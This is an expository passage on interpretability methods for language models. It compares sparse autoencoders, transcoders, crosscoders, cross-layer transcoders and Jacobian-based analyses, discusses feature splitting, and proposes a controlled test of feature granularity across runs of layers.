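SAE Match can show that a feature persists, but it is poorly suited to showing that one becomes finer. If "dog" in one layer split into "terrier" and "spaniel" in the next, a one-to-one pairing could link "dog" to only one of them and would have to pair the other with something else. The language model might well label the pair "dog" and "terrier" as "maybe", the same label it gives to pairs that are only vaguely related. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one to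 one.

### Dictionaries that span layers

Other tools build the connection between layers into the analysis. They differ in what they take in and what they have to reproduce:

| Tool | Input | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | activations of one layer | the same activations | a list of features for that layer |
| Transcoder | input of one feed-forward block | output of that block | a list of computations in the block |
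| Crosscoder | activations of several layers | the activations of all these layers | one shared list |
| Cross-layer transcoder | inputs of all feed-forward blocks | outputs of all these blocks | a list for each layer, whose entries also act on later layers |
| Jacobian sparse autoencoder | input and output of one block | both, with few links between them | two lists and the links |
| Whole-model linearisation | one text | the model's output for that text | one matrix per word or word fragment |
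| Jacobian lens | activations of one layer | their average effect on the last layer | one direction per vocabulary item |

A feed-forward block, or MLP, is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position in the text separately. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a transcoder as a much wider copy of such a block. It learns to reproduce the block's output from the same input, with only a few of its hidden units active at once. An active unit indicates that the block is doing a computation related to a particular concept. A transcoder covers only one block, so training one does not test the effect of analysing several layers at once. How fine its features are depends partly on how many hidden units the researcher gives it.

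Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, have one list of strengths for several layers:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\text{enc}}^{(\ell)} x^{(\ell)} + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(\ell)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(\ell)} f + b^{(\ell)}.$$

Each entry has a separate decoder direction for every layer, so a feature can rotate or grow from one layer to the next and still count as one feature. Analysing several layers together therefore mainly merges repeated entries. An entry can also combine weak evidence from several layers, which might reveal a distinction that is hard to see in any one of them, but this effect is difficult to separate from that of merging.

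A rough calculation for Gemma 2 shows why. Layers 10 to 25 have 16 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each, or 262,144 entries in total. Suppose every feature lasted exactly five layers, so that a fifth of the features were new at each step. There would then be

$$16{,}384 \times \big(1 + \tfrac{15}{5}\big) = 65{,}536$$

distinct features. A crosscoder with as many entries as the 16 separate dictionaries would have four entries for each of them. It could use the spare ones to split features, and we might wrongly conclude that the wider span had revealed finer ones. A crosscoder with only 16,384 entries would have the opposite problem, because it would have to merge or drop three quarters of the features. "The same dictionary size" can therefore mean the same size per layer or the same size in total, and the choice could decide the result.

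In a cross-layer transcoder, which Anthropic researchers presented in 2025, each entry takes its input from one layer but can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{j \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{(j \to \ell)} f^{(j)}.$$

Suppose a model recognises in layer 5 that a text is about Texas, and the blocks of layers 6 and 7 repeat this information. With a separate transcoder for each layer, we would probably find a chain of three Texas entries. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the chain as a single entry in layer 5 that contributes to all three layers, which shortens the path but doesn't make the Texas entry more specific.

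Anthropic uses cross-layer transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at its answer to one text. The researchers replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder and add correction terms for its errors, so that the output stays the same. They then fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for this text. As a result, the sum inside each entry splits into separate contributions from earlier entries, the words of the text and the correction terms. The graph has an arrow for each sizeable contribution.

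In Anthropic's example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. With made-up numbers, an entry that promotes "Austin" might receive 3 from a "Texas" entry, 2 from a "capital" entry and −1 from everything else, for a sum of 4. If the Austin entry needs a sum above 2 to become active, removing "Texas" switches it off, because the sum falls to 1. The graph would show a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and we could test that path by suppressing the Texas entry in the real model.

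A shorter path may also be less accurate. In the Texas chain, layer 6 might pass the information on only when the text is about geography, rather than simply repeating it. A single entry that reaches all three layers directly might give the right output for most texts and still leave out this step. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) distinguishes explanations that match a model's outputs from explanations whose intermediate steps also match. It also points out that the boundaries between layers needn't be the right boundaries between steps, because a network can often do the same computation in one layer or in several. So we can't assume that three entries are more faithful than one just because the model has three layers.

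### Linear maps of blocks and whole models

Farnik and colleagues train one sparse autoencoder on the input of a feed-forward block and another on its output, and encourage few links between the two dictionaries. To measure the links, they compute the Jacobian of the function that maps input entries to output entries. This matrix has one number for each link, and the training penalises large numbers.

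With 32,000 entries on each side and batches of 1,000 words or word fragments, the full Jacobians would contain about a trillion numbers. But if only $k$ entries are active on each side, at most $k^2$ of the numbers matter for each word. The researchers used $k = 32$, which leaves at most 1,024 numbers per word. In one comparison, training a pair of these autoencoders took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary autoencoder.

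The method made the links much sparser in Pythia-410m, a small language model, while the reconstructions got only slightly worse. The links were also sparser in the trained model than in a copy with random weights. The researchers then lowered the strength of an input entry by 1, a large change relative to the typical strength of 2.5. For 97.7% of input-output pairs, the Jacobian predicted the effect on the output entry almost exactly. In many of these pairs, the input probably has almost no effect on the output, which is easy to predict, but an accurate map of the links must also show where there are none.

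The entries scored about the same as those of ordinary sparse autoencoders on an automatic interpretability test, in which one language model writes a description of an entry and another uses it to predict where the entry is active. Sparse links therefore made the description of the block simpler without making its features easier to describe. The test doesn't measure whether the features became narrower, since "animals" and "terriers" can both be accurate descriptions.

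Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, covers the whole model. For a given text, he writes the model's output as a sum of matrices times the input vectors:

$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*.$$

To get these matrices, Golden fixes the nonlinear factors in attention, normalisation and the activation functions at their values for this text. The matrices then reproduce the output with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$.

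The matrix differs from the ordinary Jacobian. For example, at $x = 1$, the sigmoid in the function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ is 0.731. Golden's method freezes the sigmoid at that value and replaces the function with $0.731x$, which gives the correct output, 0.731. When $x$ increases to 1.1, the function rises by 0.094. The frozen version predicts a rise of only 0.073, whereas the ordinary derivative predicts 0.093. The frozen version is exact at the chosen input but less accurate around it. The ordinary Jacobian of a transformer describes small changes but generally doesn't reproduce the output itself. Golden acknowledges that his matrices are valid only at the input he computed them for.

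An exact match at one input is also a weak test, because for any input $x$ and output $y$, the matrix $y x^\top / \|x\|^2$ maps $x$ to $y$, even if $y$ comes from an unrelated model. Golden's matrices are informative because he builds them from the model's own weights.

He uses a matrix's stable rank to measure how many directions matter in it. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of these squares. If the singular values are 10, 2 and 1, the stable rank is 105/100 = 1.05, so nearly all of the effect goes through one direction. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the map from the input to layer $k$ fell steadily as $k$ increased, so for each text, the effect of a longer run of layers was concentrated in fewer directions. But the matrices are different for every text, and a thousand texts could each use a single direction and still use a thousand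 directions between them. A falling rank for one text therefore doesn't contradict claim A, that a larger sub-network gives finer features.

Golden also translated the strongest directions into words. The words in later layers probably become more specific only when the predicted next word is specific. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words for Llama 3.1 8B were unintelligible in the early layers, then changed from general bridge terms to places around San Francisco and finally to "Golden", the predicted next word. This looks like direct support for claim A, because all these runs start at the input and only their end moves. But Qwen 3 8B completed the same sentence with "only", and its words moved from infrastructure and engineering to "only", which is hardly a narrower concept.

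The Jacobian lens looks for what many texts have in common. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the research paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). For each layer $\ell$, the researchers average the ordinary Jacobian from that layer to the last one over 1,000 texts and over pairs of positions in them:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

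Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, "halfway" and "done" scored highly although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

Averaging removes distinctions that depend on context. If a direction raises the score of "bank" by 2 in texts about money and lowers it by 2 in texts about rivers, and both kinds are equally common, its average effect is zero. The vocabulary also limits the basic lens, which has no direction for a concept that takes several word fragments to write.

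The lens makes runs easier to compare because it has the same number of directions at every layer, so a longer run can't look finer just because its list is longer. The longest runs, which start in the first third of the model, gave noisy and mostly uninterpretable words. Runs that start in the middle layers gave abstract concepts, and the shortest runs mostly gave the next word. This doesn't fit a simple rule that longer runs are finer, but the comparison doesn't separate the length of a run from the layer where it starts.

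### Finer features from a larger dictionary

A researcher can get finer features without changing the layer at all, by training a larger dictionary. If each word activates $k$ of $n$ entries, the average entry is active on a share

$$\bar{p} = \frac{k}{n}$$

of all words. With $k = 32$ and $n = 32{,}768$, that is one word in 1,024. Doubling the dictionary halves the share, so the average entry responds to a narrower set of words whatever the layer represents.

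Changing $k$ has a similar effect. With the figures for Gemma 2, the average entry is active on 0.36% of words in layer 3 and 0.76% in layer 4. This difference comes directly from the sparsity of the two dictionaries, so it is not evidence that layer 4 has much broader features.

The standard documented case is feature splitting. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations from one layer of a tiny language model. The dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 entries had three: one mainly for the letters, one for the digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

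To see how size and sparsity work together, suppose a layer has three units, one each for weekdays in general, Monday and Tuesday. Its activations are (1, 1, 0) for "Monday" and (1, 0, 1) for "Tuesday", and both words are equally common.

| Number of entries | Active per word | Possible entries | Share of the activations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1, 1), "weekday" | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 1, 0), "Monday"; (1, 0, 1), "Tuesday" | 0% |
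| 3 | 2 | (1, 0, 0), "weekday"; (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), what is particular to each day | 0% |

The layer is the same in all three rows. Pressure for sparsity can also distort the last dictionary. If (1, 1, 0) replaces (0, 1, 0), "Monday" needs only one active entry, so the "weekday" entry is inactive on Mondays but still active on Tuesdays. This is called feature absorption, and Farnik and colleagues consider it unlikely to reflect the model's computation. Absorption can leave arbitrary gaps in a feature that seems broad, which matters when comparing granularity.

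Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, found a similar structure in real models. They collected the activations of a feed-forward block's units in a matrix $A$ and approximated it as

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, made up of a small group of units, and $Y$ records how strongly it is active for each word. Features for different weekdays shared a core group of units and differed in a few others. Applying the same method to the features themselves merged narrow features into broader ones, such as JavaScript and Python into programming. This is the reverse of feature splitting, and it also happens within a single layer.

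Their study is also a good example of a fair comparison. For each feature, they generated five sentences that expressed its description and five neutral ones, then measured whether the feature responded more to the first group. Sparse autoencoders with the same number of entries, trained on the same texts, did worse, so the advantage must come from the method.

The features did comparatively well in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this layer mixes fewer concepts because the text has passed through less attention, but Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early features are especially mixed. They could both be right, since their observations come from different models and different parts of the layer. Still, we can't safely explain poor matches in Gemma 2 by saying that early features are coarse.

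Brill (2024), in *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice*, attributes feature splitting to the structure of the data. In his mathematical model, inputs that call for similar behaviour form clusters, which contain smaller clusters, and so on down to the resolution of the dataset. A larger dictionary can give separate entries to smaller clusters. If this is right, there is no single correct dictionary size, and more data or a larger network should also reveal finer features. Brill shows his model is qualitatively consistent with feature splitting but doesn't test it with measurements of his own.

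Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues described in 2025, train one dictionary to contain several levels of detail. A small group of entries must reconstruct the activations on its own, and so must each larger group, which includes the smaller ones. The smallest group tends to learn broad features, and the later entries add detail. A researcher can then choose between broad and narrow features of one layer without training a new dictionary for each size.

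### A controlled test

To find out whether a longer run of layers has finer features, we have to vary only the length of the run. We can't do this with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, because the activations after layer 8, for example, are the same whether we treat them as the output of layer 8, of layers 5–8 or of the whole model up to that point.

Centroids, the sums of the Jacobian's rows, depend on the run of layers. Walker and colleagues note that runs that start at the same layer but end at different ones have centroids in the same space, so we can train dictionaries of the same shape on them. In a twelve-layer model, we could start at layer 5 and compare four runs: layer 5 alone, layers 5–6, 5–8 and 5–12. We would compute the centroids for the same texts, scale them to the same average length and train dictionaries with the same $n$ and $k$ for the same number of steps.

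A transformer's skip connections add the identity matrix to the Jacobian of every run, so every centroid contains the same vector of ones. This vector carries no information about the text, so the analysis needs to remove it by subtracting the average centroid.

We also need a measure of how specific a feature is, chosen before anyone looks at the results. The share of words on which the average entry is active won't do, because it equals $k/n$ for every run. Instead, we could use an existing hierarchy of concepts. For each entry, we would take the 200 words that activate it most strongly, find the narrowest group $G$ in the hierarchy that contains at least 90% of them, and calculate

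$$\text{specificity} = -\log_2 (\text{share of all words in the texts that belong to } G).$$

If one word in 8 concerned an animal, one in 64 a dog and one in 1,024 a terrier, the features for these concepts would score 3, 6 and 10. Features for grammar or punctuation would not fit into such a hierarchy, so we would have to report how many features the measure leaves out.

The texts and the definition of a feature also have to stay fixed, because changing either one alone can change the result. Lee and colleagues give an example of each. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at identifying which pieces belonged to the player about to move.

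Even with everything fixed, the dictionaries may not describe all runs equally well. If the centroids of layers 5–12 are harder to reconstruct, a dictionary of fixed size might miss some of their fine features. We could instead fix the reconstruction error and look for the smallest dictionary that achieves it, much as Gauderis and colleagues propose to find the simplest explanation that is accurate enough. But the longer run would then get a larger dictionary, which by itself tends to produce finer features. It is best to train dictionaries of several sizes for every run. We could then find, for example, that going from layer 5 to layers 5–8 increases the features' specificity as much as doubling the dictionary size.

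The test also needs a model with random weights for comparison. Farnik and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on random and trained transformers, so a good score alone doesn't prove that the model learned a feature. Training each dictionary several times would show how much the specificity varies by chance.

These studies have each done part of the test, but none has done all of it:

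| Study | What it did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | kept the start fixed and extended the run | a dictionary, a measure of specificity and a large set of texts |
| Farnik and colleagues | kept size and sparsity fixed and compared with random weights | runs of different lengths |
| Shafran and colleagues | matched dictionary size and texts | runs of different lengths |
| Walker and colleagues | trained dictionaries on centroids | runs of different lengths |

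If specificity rose with the length of the run in the trained model but not in the random one, this would support claim A for features. We would still not know whether the increase came from including more layers or from ending closer to the output. To find out, we could fix the last layer and vary the first, comparing layer 12 alone with layers 9–12 and 5–12. The centroids for these runs belong to different input spaces, but we could still compare their specificity scores, because the measure depends only on which words activate an entry.
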